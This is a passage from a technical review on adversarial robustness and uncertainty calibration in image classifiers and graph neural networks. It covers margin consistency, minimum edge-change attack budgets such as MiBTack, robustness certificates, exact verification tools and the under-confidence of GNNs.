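To prove this, first suppose that the model is margin-consistent, and take a finite set of inputs. Among the inputs with $\rho(x)\le\varepsilon$, let the cut-off $\lambda$ be the logit margin of the one with the largest input margin. Both margins put the inputs in the same order, so every fragile input falls at or below the cut-off and every other input falls above it. Now suppose that the model is not margin-consistent. Then there are two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, such that $x_1$ has the larger input margin but the logit margin of $x_2$ is at least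 as large as that of $x_1$. If $\varepsilon$ equals the input margin of $x_2$, only $x_2$ is fragile of the two. But any cut-off high enough to include $x_2$ also includes $x_1$, so no cut-off separates them.

Real networks satisfy the condition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that compares all pairs of inputs, to measure how closely. Without ties, $\tau$ is the share of pairs that both margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.75 means that the orders agree for 87.5% of pairs, and a $\tau$ of 0.28 means that they agree for 64%.

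They tested 32 adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To estimate input margins, they used an attack called FAB, which looks for a minimal change, and put no limit on the change's size. They measured size as the largest change to any single pixel value (the L-infinity norm). For 30 of the models, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.85 in their table of results, although the text gives a maximum of 0.86. The correlations were only slightly lower for ten CIFAR-10 models trained against L2 attacks (0.66 to 0.80) and for five ImageNet models (0.63 to 0.78).

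The two exceptions were CIFAR-10 models with correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, both trained with methods designed to enlarge the input margin. Neither was unusually fragile, and the second classified 64% of the test images correctly under attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel value. A CIFAR-100 model with a correlation of 0.83 classified only 19% correctly under the same attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the strength of the correlation does not depend on a model's accuracy under attack, so one cannot infer margin consistency from overall robustness.

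In both exceptional models, the layer before the class scores still contained information about the distance to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the input margin from this layer. Its estimates correlated with the attack's distances at 0.57 and 0.62, well above the correlations for the logit margins. This fits the Lipschitz bound, since a model can enlarge some input margins without enlarging the logit margins if its outputs change more slowly around those images. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) also derives a local form of this bound.

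This is strong evidence for a version of claim 1 that replaces confidence with the logit margin. With more than two classes, the margin and confidence can rank images differently. The correlation also does not use true labels, so it cannot show whether robust predictions are better calibrated.

Ngnawé and colleagues doubted that input margins mean much for fragile models, because if an attack of the permitted size can flip every image, there is no robust group to detect. But the distances can still differ and have a meaningful order, as the results for ordinary networks show. The objection is stronger when the distances are whole numbers. Zhang and colleagues needed only about 1.3 edge changes per node against a GCN, so many nodes must have had the same measured budget, and tied nodes can't be ranked against each other.

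### Robust models compared with ordinary ones

Adversarial training also lets researchers compare whole models. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) collected 71 adversarially trained models and trained an ordinary counterpart for each architecture. The robust models were consistently less over-confident, even on unaltered images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found that the robust models in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark, were significantly under-confident, which worsened their calibration.

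The findings are compatible because Grabinski and colleagues used "over-confidence" to mean the average confidence of the wrong predictions. Two invented models show the difference:

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Mean confidence overall | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Robust model | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.61 | −0.24 |

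The robust model is much less confident when it is wrong, which helps to spot errors. But its overall confidence is much too low, while the ordinary model's is nearly right.

Grabinski and colleagues noted that robust models are not always better calibrated on unaltered images. They reported a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.67 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 models and 0.19 for the robust ones. The first figure is hard to accept, because a model that is over-confident in every bin and right on 90% of images cannot have an ECE above 0.10. The direction of the difference in confidence is more credible than the size of these calibration errors.

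*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with an ECE of 1.1% on ordinary test images. Its ECE rose to 24.2% when half of the test images came from outside the dataset and had random labels. The paper also recommends fitting a temperature to each model before comparing their confidences, because differently trained models can use different scales.

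On corrupted images, adversarially trained models can remain better calibrated than standard ones even after temperature scaling. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) on corrupted CIFAR-10 of 0.166 for a standard model and 0.105 for one trained against L2 attacks. With a temperature fitted to each model, the errors were 0.113 and 0.058. A difference in logit scale alone therefore does not explain the gap, though this is still a comparison between models.

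### Accuracy at equal confidence

Even within one model, the binned test does not show whether robustness helps predict accuracy once confidence is known. Suppose that a classifier is right on 99% of images with confidence 0.99 and on 55% of images with confidence 0.70, whatever their input margins. If the robust bin contains only the images with confidence 0.99 and the fragile bin only those with confidence 0.70, their calibration errors are 0.00 and 0.15. Claim 2 then holds, even though the margin adds no information about accuracy beyond what the confidence gives. A stricter test would compare the accuracy of fragile and robust images with the same confidence.

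Kalita and Singh (2026) ran a similar test in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They applied six mild changes to each image: rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. They then computed a consistency score from how often the predicted class stayed the same and how little the confidence changed. In 201 evaluations, they compared how well this score and plain confidence detected errors, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

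On unaltered images, consistency did worse than confidence on average in every family of models. For convolutional networks with fixed pretrained layers, its AUROC was 0.057 lower (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

Kalita and Singh explained this with an inequality like the Lipschitz bound. If a change to the image moves the class scores by a vector $\Delta$, it can flip the prediction only if

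$$m(x)\le\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$$

Whether a prediction stays the same therefore depends on the logit margin, which can be read from the unaltered output, and on how the scores change. The change in scores adds information about errors only if it differs between right and wrong predictions with similar logit margins. At a fixed margin, the size of the change predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515 (chance is 0.5).

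This result weakens the case for using robustness as an extra sign of correctness, but it does not refute the findings of Qin and colleagues. A mild rotation or blur is not the smallest adversarial change, and an image can keep the same predicted label under all six changes while lying very close to the decision boundary in some other direction. The input margin could still predict errors among predictions with equal confidence.

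Consistency added information in two situations where confidence was misleading. It outperformed the logit margin on CIFAR-10 images with noise, but the gain did not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of corruption. When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, consistency also separated unaltered images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for confidence. An AUROC below 0.5 means the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the unaltered ones.

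Many stable predictions can also be wrong. On a set of retinal scans, the average consistency score was far above the accuracy, and training the whole network on such scans did not remove the gap. The gap arose partly because the classes had different proportions in the training and test data. Correcting for this closed about 40% of it.

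## Measuring how many edge changes flip each node's prediction

Ranking nodes the way the image studies ranked images requires each node's minimum budget, which most attacks on GNNs do not produce. Instead, the researcher fixes a budget of edge changes, and the attack makes the prediction as wrong as possible within it. For a single node, the result shows only whether the prediction flipped. If the budget is three changes, nodes that need one and three changes both count as flipped, while nodes that need four and twenty both count as safe.

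Ranking the nodes instead by their probabilities after the attack would mix the model's confidence into the measure of robustness, because a node whose predicted class still leads by 0.6 after three edge changes probably had a large lead to begin with. Repeating the attack with limits of one, two, three and more changes would show how many it takes to flip each node's prediction, but Zhang and colleagues considered this too slow.

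A common compromise is to limit the number of edge changes for each node to its degree, which is too many for some nodes and too few for others. On Cora, two attacks with this rule made 765 and 779 edge changes for the 250 target nodes and still didn't flip every prediction. An attack that adapted the limit to each node flipped all of them with 330 changes.

### A search with a changing budget

The adaptive attack is MiBTack, which Zhang and colleagues designed for this purpose. It describes a change to the graph by a vector $\delta$ with one entry for each possible neighbour of the target node. An entry of 1 switches that edge, adding it if it is absent and deleting it if it is present. There are far too many combinations of zeros and ones to try them all, so MiBTack lets each entry take any value from 0 to 1, as if one could add or delete a fraction of an edge. The loss then has a gradient:

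$$\mathcal L(\delta)=p_y(\delta)-\max_{c\neq y}p_c(\delta)$$

Here $y$ is the node's true class, and the loss becomes negative once another class has a higher probability. Starting from a budget of $\Delta=1$, MiBTack repeats four steps:

1. Move $\delta$ a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.
2. Find the entry of $\delta$ that ranks just below the top $\Delta$, subtract its value from every entry, and set any negative results to zero. At most $\Delta$ entries remain positive.
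3. Round every positive entry up to 1, and classify the node in the resulting graph.
4. If the prediction is now wrong, save the set of edges if it is the smallest so far, and reduce the budget to $\min(\Delta-1,\,(1-\beta)\Delta)$. If not, raise it to $\max(\Delta+1,\,(1+\beta)\Delta)$.

For example, suppose the budget is 2 and the entries after the gradient step are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The third-largest entry is 0.5, and subtracting it from every entry leaves 0.4, 0.1 and three values that are zero or negative. After rounding, the attack switches the first two edges. The next round has a budget of 1 if this flips the prediction and 3 if it doesn't.

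Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so budgets of up to ten change by one edge at a time and larger budgets change by a tenth of their size. The search therefore crosses the decision boundary repeatedly. After it reaches the boundary, the step sizes shrink and a countdown of 800 rounds begins, although the budgets usually settled within 200 rounds.

### Which class to aim for

The loss compares the true class with the most probable other class, so the gradient initially points towards the class with the second-highest probability. Another class may take fewer edge changes to reach, as can happen in a linear model with three classes. For node 352 in Cora, the second-highest probability is only 0.02 above the third, a gap too small to show which class's decision boundary is nearer.

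Suppose a node has probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for classes A, B and C, so that A leads B by 0.50 and C by 0.60. For simplicity, let each edge change affect only one of these leads. The best three changes towards B reduce A's lead by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, while each change towards C reduces it by 0.35. A greedy search always makes the single change that lowers the loss most. It starts with B because this leaves the smallest lead (0.20 instead of 0.25). It then continues with B and needs three changes, although two changes towards C would have been enough.

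MiBTack avoids this mistake by testing one edge change towards each wrong class before the main search. It then starts with the class for which that change reduces the lead most, which is C in this example. This rule is a heuristic because it compares how much the first change reduces the lead, not how many changes each class would need. If A had led C by 0.90 instead, the rule would still have selected C, although reaching it would take three changes, no fewer than reaching B.

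### An attack gives an upper bound

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum budget, so the measured budget depends on how well the attack searches. To see how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of MiBTack and counted the edge changes needed to flip a GCN's predictions for 250 nodes in each of four graphs. Three are citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed), and the fourth, Polblogs, is a network of political blogs.

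| Graph | Greedy search | MiBTack without the choice of starting class | Full MiBTack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 385 | 364 | 330 |
| CiteSeer | 484 | 459 | 444 |
| Polblogs | 2,038 | 1,967 | 1,961 |
| PubMed | 357 | 353 | 348 |

All three versions flipped every prediction. On Cora, the greedy search used 55 (17%) more changes than the full method. Budgets on Cora are so small that a single unnecessary change can move a node past a large share of the others in a ranking. The starting class had almost no effect on Polblogs, which has only two classes and so only one wrong class to aim for.

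The totals for the full method are also upper bounds. On CiteSeer, one of the greedy attacks that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison needed 438 changes, six fewer than MiBTack. It is therefore better to run several attacks and keep the smallest successful result for each node, which is still an upper bound.

The attack also has to suit the model. JacGCN is a defended GCN that removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. On Cora, attacks computed for an ordinary GCN left JacGCN's accuracy on the target nodes at around 0.7. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the search to edges that JacGCN would keep, the accuracy fell sharply, and the attack needed only slightly more changes. The first attack alone would have made many of the defended model's nodes seem much more robust than they were.

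### Are the errors random?

Random errors in the budgets would mostly weaken a correlation with confidence, but errors that depend on confidence or degree could create one. There is little evidence on whether the errors depend on either. Zhang and colleagues noted that the greedy attacks fell furthest behind on Polblogs, where nodes have many edges and large budgets, and suggested that greedy errors accumulate with each step. The excess was 77 edges on Polblogs and 55 on Cora, which fits this explanation, but the Polblogs excess was only 4% of the total.

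If errors do accumulate, they should be larger for well-connected nodes, whose budgets tend to be higher. This alone would have little effect on a ranking, because an error that grows steadily with the true budget doesn't change the order. But two nodes with the same true budget will be ranked differently if their errors differ.

Errors that depend on confidence would be more serious, because overestimating the budgets of confident nodes would make claim 1 look stronger than it is. This could happen because probabilities change very little with the class scores when confidence is near 1. With two classes, the slope is $\hat c(1-\hat c)$, which is 0.24 at a confidence of 0.60 and 0.01 at 0.99. A search that follows probabilities therefore has a much weaker gradient for confident nodes. MiBTack rescales the gradient to a fixed length, which should remove most of this effect, but Zhang and colleagues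 did not report whether the errors vary with confidence.

For small budgets, one can check the attack by brute force. On Cora, there are 2,484 ways to change one of the target's own edges, and a computer can try them all. If none flips the prediction but an attack succeeds with two changes, the budget is exactly two. There are about 3.1 million ways to change two edges, which are still feasible to try for a sample of nodes. Three changes give more than 2.5 billion combinations, so one needs a proof that doesn't require trying each one.

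### A certificate gives a lower bound

Such a proof is called a certificate. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) developed one in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* for changes to node features, such as adding or removing words in the documents of a citation network. They start from the worst-case margin, the smallest lead that the predicted class can have over another class under any permitted change. If this margin is positive for every other class, no permitted change flips the prediction.

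The exact worst case is too hard to compute, so the method enlarges the set of possibilities until the problem becomes tractable. Features can take any value between 0 and 1, and the ReLU function no longer has to give its exact output. For example, if the permitted changes keep a ReLU's input between −1 and 3, the true output for an input of 1 is 1, but the relaxed version allows anything from 1 to 1.5. The upper limit comes from the straight line joining the outputs at the two ends of the range. The enlarged set contains every real possibility, so its minimum cannot be higher than the true one. A positive minimum therefore proves robustness, but a negative one is inconclusive because it may occur at a combination of values that no real change can produce.

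Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, certified predictions against edge changes. Their method covers models that first compute class scores from each node's own features and then average these scores over the graph. The weights come from personalised PageRank, the share of time that a random walker spends at each node when it keeps returning to the target. For fixed scores, the lead of class $y$ over class $c$ at node $t$ is

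$$m_{y,c}(t)=\sum_u \pi_t(u)\,\big(H_{u,y}-H_{u,c}\big)$$

where $\pi_t(u)$ is the weight of node $u$ and $H_{u,c}$ is its score for class $c$. An attacker who changes edges can change only the weights, so the worst case is the graph that steers the walker towards nodes that favour the other class.

How hard it is to find this graph depends on how the attacker is limited. If the only limit is on the number of edge changes at each node, Bojchevski and Günnemann's algorithm finds the exact worst case efficiently. A limit on the total makes the problem NP-hard, so they compute a lower bound on the margin instead. The minimum budget is a total, so it belongs to the hard case, but the algorithm for per-node limits still gives a valid lower bound on it. If a prediction stays the same under up to two changes at every node at once, it also stays the same under any two changes in total, so its minimum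 budget is at least three. This bound can be very loose, because the prediction must also hold under attacks that alter thousands of edges.

Neither certificate gives edge budgets for an ordinary GCN, because the first covers changes to features and the second applies only to models that keep the scores separate from the averaging.

### Exact budgets

Recent methods can close the gap between the two bounds, at least for restricted attacks. In *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) translated the model and the permitted changes into constraints that have a solution only if some permitted change flips the prediction. Their tool, GNNev, starts with the constraints for the last layer. If these have no solution, the prediction is robust. Otherwise, GNNev adds the constraints for the layer before. The method handles feature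 changes, edge deletions and edge additions.

Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, replaced the general-purpose solver with RobLight, a search designed for GNNs. RobLight first marks every edge that an attacker could change as undecided, then runs two quick checks. The first tests whether the changes made so far already flip the prediction when all undecided edges keep their original state. The second computes the highest and lowest scores each class could reach under any choice of the undecided edges. If the predicted class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, no choice of those edges can flip the prediction. When neither check gives an answer, the search picks one undecided edge and repeats the checks with that edge present and with it absent.

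At worst, the number of cases doubles with every undecided edge, but the checks usually end the search much earlier. Lu and colleagues tested every node of Cora with limits of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions, which made 10,832 problems. For models that sum the vectors of a node's neighbours, RobLight solved 10,826 of these problems within five minutes each, and GNNev solved 8,122.

RobLight can also find the largest number of changes that never flips a prediction, which is the minimum budget minus one. Lu and colleagues did this for four-layer models on all 2,708 documents, treating citations as one-way links and allowing only deletions. For the models that add up neighbours' vectors, the minimum budgets were as follows:

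| Deletions needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 580 | 349 | 172 | 94 | 39 | 10 |

The search ran out of time on 17 documents. Lu and colleagues listed the other 1,447 as robust, which presumably means that no set of deletions flips their predictions. Some of these documents may be robust because they have no incoming links. Such a document receives nothing from other documents, so deleting links cannot affect its prediction. A ranking by these budgets would therefore partly separate documents with incoming links from those without.

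An exact budget holds only for the changes that the researcher permits. Liu and colleagues permitted edge additions only between a few sampled pairs of nodes, because the computation grows quickly with the number of candidates. An attacker who can add any edge may need fewer changes, so the exact budget for a restricted attacker is an upper bound on the budget for an unrestricted one. It cannot replace a certificate that covers every change.

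Exact budgets could help settle whether attack errors are random. One could run an attack that permits the same deletions on the same model, subtract each node's exact budget from the number of deletions the attack needed, and check whether the difference varies with degree or confidence.

### Reporting an interval

Where exact computation is out of reach, a certificate and an attack together place a node's budget in an interval. If no $k$ changes can flip the prediction and an attack succeeds with $a$, then

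$$k+1\;\le\;\rho(v)\;\le\;a$$

Here are four invented nodes:

| Node | Certified against | Smallest successful attack | Minimum budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 change | 2 changes | 2 |
| B | 1 change | 5 changes | 2 to 5 |
| C | 5 changes | 8 changes | 6 to 8 |
| D | none | 3 changes | 1 to 3 |

Node C is certainly the most robust. The intervals show that D could be more fragile than A, although the attacks alone would rank D as more robust. A node that survives every attack tried has an interval with no upper end because, as Liu and colleagues point out, failing to find an attack does not imply robustness.

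The lower and upper bounds must refer to the same model and the same permitted changes. A prediction can be certified against four edge deletions and still flip after two additions, but combining these results would give an impossible interval from 5 to 2. The width of the intervals is also worth checking, because certificates may be looser for well-connected nodes. If so, the lower bounds will understate how robust those nodes are, and this error will affect any correlation that uses only the lower bounds.

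### Certificates that contain the confidence

One popular type of certificate is unsuitable for testing a link with confidence. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier $f$ with a majority vote: it adds random noise to the input many times and predicts the class that $f$ chooses most often. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that $f$ chooses the most common class and the second most common one. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, no change of Euclidean length less than

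$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that moving the input by a distance $d$ can lower $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $d/\sigma$ and raise $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most the same amount. The two can therefore meet only once $d$ reaches $R$.

With two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the formula reduces to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma=0.5$, a vote share of 0.84 gives a radius of 0.50, and a share of 0.98 gives 1.03. With $\sigma$ fixed, the radius depends only on $p_A$ and increases with it, so ranking inputs by radius or by vote share gives the same order. The rank correlation would be perfect even if the true distances to the boundary were unrelated to the vote shares.

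*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a review from 2020, describes how researchers carried smoothing over to edge changes. The noise then switches edges on and off at random. Suppose that it switches each possible edge with probability $q<\tfrac12$. Changing one edge of the original graph can make any particular noisy graph more likely by a factor of at most $(1-q)/q$. After $r$ changes, the classes other than A therefore have a total probability of at most $(1-p_A)\big(\tfrac{1-q}{q}\big)^r$. Class A keeps its majority as long as this is less than one half, which holds if

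$$r<\frac{\ln\dfrac{1}{2(1-p_A)}}{\ln\dfrac{1-q}{q}}$$

For $q=0.2$, a vote share of 0.90 certifies one edge change, 0.98 certifies two and 0.995 certifies three. In practice, one would use a much lower probability for adding edges than for deleting them, because $q=0.2$ would add more than 600,000 edges to Cora, which has about 5,000. Using separate probabilities changes the formula, but the certified number still depends on the node only through its vote shares. It never falls as $p_A$ rises, so the association again holds by construction, apart from ties due to rounding.

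The vote share differs from the original model's softmax confidence. Comparing the certified radius with that confidence is a real test, but only of whether confident predictions are stable under random noise, and the smallest adversarial change may be much smaller than typical noise. The certificate also applies to the vote, not to the original model. To find out whether a smoothed model's confidence follows its robustness, a researcher could attack the smoothed model and compare its confidence with the resulting budgets. Liu and colleagues add that smoothing guarantees are probabilistic because they rely on vote shares estimated from a finite number of noisy copies.

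The same problem can arise without smoothing. Chernikova, Laber and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks*, treated node features as uncertain measurements and calculated how this uncertainty affects the class scores. Their certificate guarantees, with a chosen probability, that a feature change of length $\epsilon$ leaves the prediction correct if

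$$\epsilon<\min_{c\neq y}\frac{\mu_c-s_c\sqrt{(1-\delta_c)/\delta_c}}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

where $\mu_c$ and $s_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true class's lead over class $c$, $\delta_c$ is the permitted probability of failure for that class, and $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant. For $\delta_c=0.1$ the square root is 3. If the mean lead is 4, raising its standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 lowers the numerator from 2.5 to 1, so the certified length falls by 60%. Such a certificate is a legitimate guarantee, but uncertainty is one of its ingredients, so a correlation between the two says nothing about the model. The Lipschitz bound $m(x)/L$ has the same drawback when one uses it as a measure of robustness, because its numerator is the logit margin.

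Attack budgets and exact budgets avoid this circularity because they depend only on which changes flip the predicted class. An attack may use probabilities to guide its search, but anyone can verify the result by classifying the node in the altered graph.

### Choices to fix beforehand

A node's minimum budget is defined only after the researcher decides what an attacker may do and what counts as success. Different decisions can rank the same nodes differently, so the researcher should make them before looking at any correlation with confidence.

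Budgets for edge changes and feature changes have different units, and a node can be robust to one kind of change but fragile to the other. In a network of Amazon reviewers, Liu and colleagues found that changing only the recorded length of usernames flipped 29.1% of one model's predictions. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) covers small numerical changes to features in models that classify whole graphs, so its guarantees cannot replace edge budgets.

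The measure depends on whether the attacker can add edges, delete them or both. If an attacker can only delete the target's own edges, the number of changes needed to flip a node with two edges is one, two or, if no deletion works, infinity. This ties the measure closely to degree. Allowing additions removes this limit. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the PageRank certificate to attack budgets that weight additions and deletions differently.

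**Direct or indirect changes.** Allowing changes beyond the target node's own edges can lower the number of changes needed to flip its prediction, but never raise it. On Cora, it also enlarges the search from 2,484 possible edges to about 3.1 million.

A node's budget, the number of edge changes needed to flip its prediction, can be reported as a raw count or divided by the node's degree, and the two can rank nodes differently. If a node with 30 edges needs nine changes and a node with three edges needs two, the first has the larger count but the smaller ratio (0.30 against 0.67). The count measures an attacker's effort, and the ratio measures how much of the neighbourhood has to change. On Cora and CiteSeer, Zhang and colleagues found many nodes whose budgets were less than half their degree. Dividing by degree also introduces a new dependence on degree, so it is not a neutral correction.

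GNNev and RobLight start from a node's predicted class, while MiBTack starts from its true class. Starting from the predicted class is safer for testing claim 2 because the edge-change budget then doesn't also measure whether the original prediction was correct.

The results also depend on which flips count, and some verification tools save time by checking only one alternative class. When Lu and colleagues did this on Cora, 9,132 of the 10,832 combinations of node and limit came out as robust. The number fell to 6,824 when they counted a flip to any other class.

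## Choosing an uncertainty score and checking its calibration

A test of claim 1 compares the ranking of nodes by minimum budget with their ranking by an uncertainty score. The choice of score matters because different scores can rank the same nodes differently. The scale of the scores also matters, because GNNs usually assign too little confidence to their predictions, and the standard correction for this can change the uncertainty ranking.

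### Three scores from one output

Confidence, entropy and the logit margin all come from a single run of the trained model. The logit margin can even be recovered from the probabilities, since it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two highest. Here are two invented nodes in a problem with six classes:

| Node | Probabilities | Confidence | Entropy | Probability gap | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
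| A | 0.51, 0.49, the rest near 0 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.50, then five times 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.61 |

B's entropy is more than twice A's. But A is almost at a tie between two classes, while B's predicted class is five times as probable as any other. B's entropy is high because the remaining probability is spread over five classes, which has little to do with how close any of them is to becoming the predicted class. Confidence is nearly the same for both nodes and slightly higher for A. Only the two gaps rank B as further from a tie.

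This makes the logit margin the most natural score to compare with the minimum budget, and Ngnawé and colleagues used it for the same reason in their work on images. B's larger margin doesn't guarantee that B is harder to flip, because an edge change may reduce its margin much more than A's, and an attacker can aim for any of five classes.

For claim 2, however, the score has to be confidence, because confidence is a probability and can be compared with accuracy. An entropy of 1.50 or a margin of 1.61 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. If the model is well calibrated, A and B are about equally likely to be wrong, even though one is much closer to a tie than the other.

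### Scores for epistemic uncertainty

The direct test of claim 3 is to train the model several times and compare the outputs. The compute required grows with the number of runs. Klabunde and Lemmerich used fifty copies, which is practical on Cora but much less so on a graph with millions of nodes.

Averaging the copies' probabilities also creates a new predictor, an ensemble, with its own calibration and budgets. A researcher who uses the ensemble's confidence should therefore attack the ensemble, not one of its members. If one copy gives the two classes 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, the ensemble gives 0.7 and 0.3. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the mean confidence of its members, so if the members are under-confident and averaging doesn't reduce accuracy, the ensemble will be at least as under-confident overall.

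Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute than an ensemble. Dropout sets a random part of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, and the Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training. Running the model 50 times gives 50 slightly different outputs for each node, from which one can compute mutual information as for an ensemble. But all of the outputs come from one set of trained weights, and how much they vary depends on the dropout rate the researcher chose. They don't show what a new training run would have produced, so they can't be used to test claim 3 as stated.

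Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, in *Graph Posterior Network*, proposed a model (GPN) that estimates epistemic uncertainty in a single run. A neural network first converts each node's own features into a short vector. For each class, the model then estimates how common such vectors are and turns the result into a pseudo-count $\beta_{u,c}$, which works like a number of observed examples of class $c$. Finally, it averages these counts over the graph with personalised PageRank weights $\pi_v(u)$ and adds one to each class:

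$$\alpha_{v,c}=1+\sum_u \pi_v(u)\,\beta_{u,c},\qquad p_{v,c}=\frac{\alpha_{v,c}}{\sum_k\alpha_{v,k}}$$

The sum of the $\alpha_{v,k}$ is the node's evidence, and low evidence means high epistemic uncertainty. For example, with two classes, $\alpha_{v,k}$ values of 9 and 1 give a confidence of 0.9 with evidence of 10, while values of 90 and 10 give the same confidence with evidence of 100.

In a GPN, evidence also affects robustness directly. Suppose an attacker adds edges that shift a share $w$ of the PageRank weight to a node with counts of 0 for the predicted class and 50 for the other. The predicted class originally leads by 8 in the first case and 80 in the second, so its lead becomes $8(1-w)-50w$ or $80(1-w)-50w$. The prediction flips once $w$ exceeds 0.14 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. A correlation between evidence and budget in a GPN would therefore come partly from the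 GPN's design, and we could infer little from it about an ordinary GCN.

Stadler and colleagues compared the scores by removing some classes from the training labels and checking whether nodes from those classes received higher uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC in percent for an entropy-based aleatoric score and an epistemic score.

| Model | CoraML | Amazon Photos | OGBN Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
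| GCN with dropout | 81.3 / 71.7 | 80.9 / 70.1 | 65.4 / 64.2 |
| GCN ensemble | 81.9 / 74.2 | 82.7 / 88.5 | 65.9 / 70.8 |
| GPN | 83.3 / 86.3 | 82.7 / 92.0 | 66.3 / 74.8 |

Dropout's epistemic score did worse than its aleatoric score on all three graphs, while the ensemble's epistemic score did better than its aleatoric score on two. GPN's evidence was the best score on every graph. But aleatoric scores worked better than epistemic ones for finding misclassified nodes. That task is closer to the one in claims 1 and 2, where the nodes belong to known classes and the aim is to decide which predictions to trust. GPN also assumes that neighbouring nodes tend to have similar uncertainty, which may be false where edges mostly join different classes.

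| Score | What it measures | Cost | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Estimated chance of being right | One run | 1 and 2 |
| Logit margin | Lead over the runner-up | One run | 1, with the margin in place of confidence |
| Entropy | Spread over all classes | One run | 1, as a secondary score |
| Disagreement between retrained models | Effect of randomness in training | One training per model | 3 |
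| Monte Carlo dropout | Effect of removing parts of one network | One training, many runs | None directly |
| GPN evidence | Similarity to known examples, on the node and around it | One run of a special model | None directly |

### GNNs are usually under-confident

Whichever score a study uses for claim 1, it needs the model's confidence for claim 2, and most GNNs' confidence is too low. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration*, using GCNs and graph attention networks (GATs), which learn how much weight to give each neighbour. On Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and CoraFull, a larger version of Cora with 70 classes, accuracy was higher than mean confidence in most of the 20 confidence bins, and many correct predictions had low confidence. Image classifiers, by contrast, are usually overconfident.

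The degree of miscalibration varies widely. On Coauthor Physics, the exception that Hsu and colleagues found, GCNs were well calibrated, with no clear bias in either direction. In *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained five designs on three citation networks with the settings from the original publications, and all five were under-confident on every network. The ECE ranged from 4.4% for APPNP on PubMed to 53.6% for SGC on CiteSeer. SGC classified 72.5% of the CiteSeer test nodes correctly, so if it was under-confident in every bin, its mean confidence was only about 19%, close to the 16.7% it would have if it gave all six classes equal probability.

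### Weight decay and training time

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, traced part of the problem to weight decay. This common training technique adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ to the loss to keep the weights small. With learning rate $\eta$, each training step then multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ before adding the usual correction from the data. In the final layer, this shrinks all the class scores together, which has the same effect as a temperature of

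$$\tau=\frac{1}{1-\eta\lambda}>1$$

In a single step the effect is tiny. With $\eta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, the weights shrink by 0.0005%. But the shrinkage recurs at every step, and training settles where it balances the pull of the data towards higher confidence. A model with one weight $w$ shows how much the balance can matter. Suppose that it has a single training example, whose correct class leads by $w$. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-w})+\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$, and it is lowest where

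$$\frac{1}{1+e^{w}}=\lambda w$$

For $\lambda=0.05$ the solution is $w=2.1$, with a confidence of 0.89, and for $\lambda=0.005$ it is $w=3.9$, with a confidence of 0.98. Without weight decay there is no solution, and $w$ keeps growing as long as training continues.

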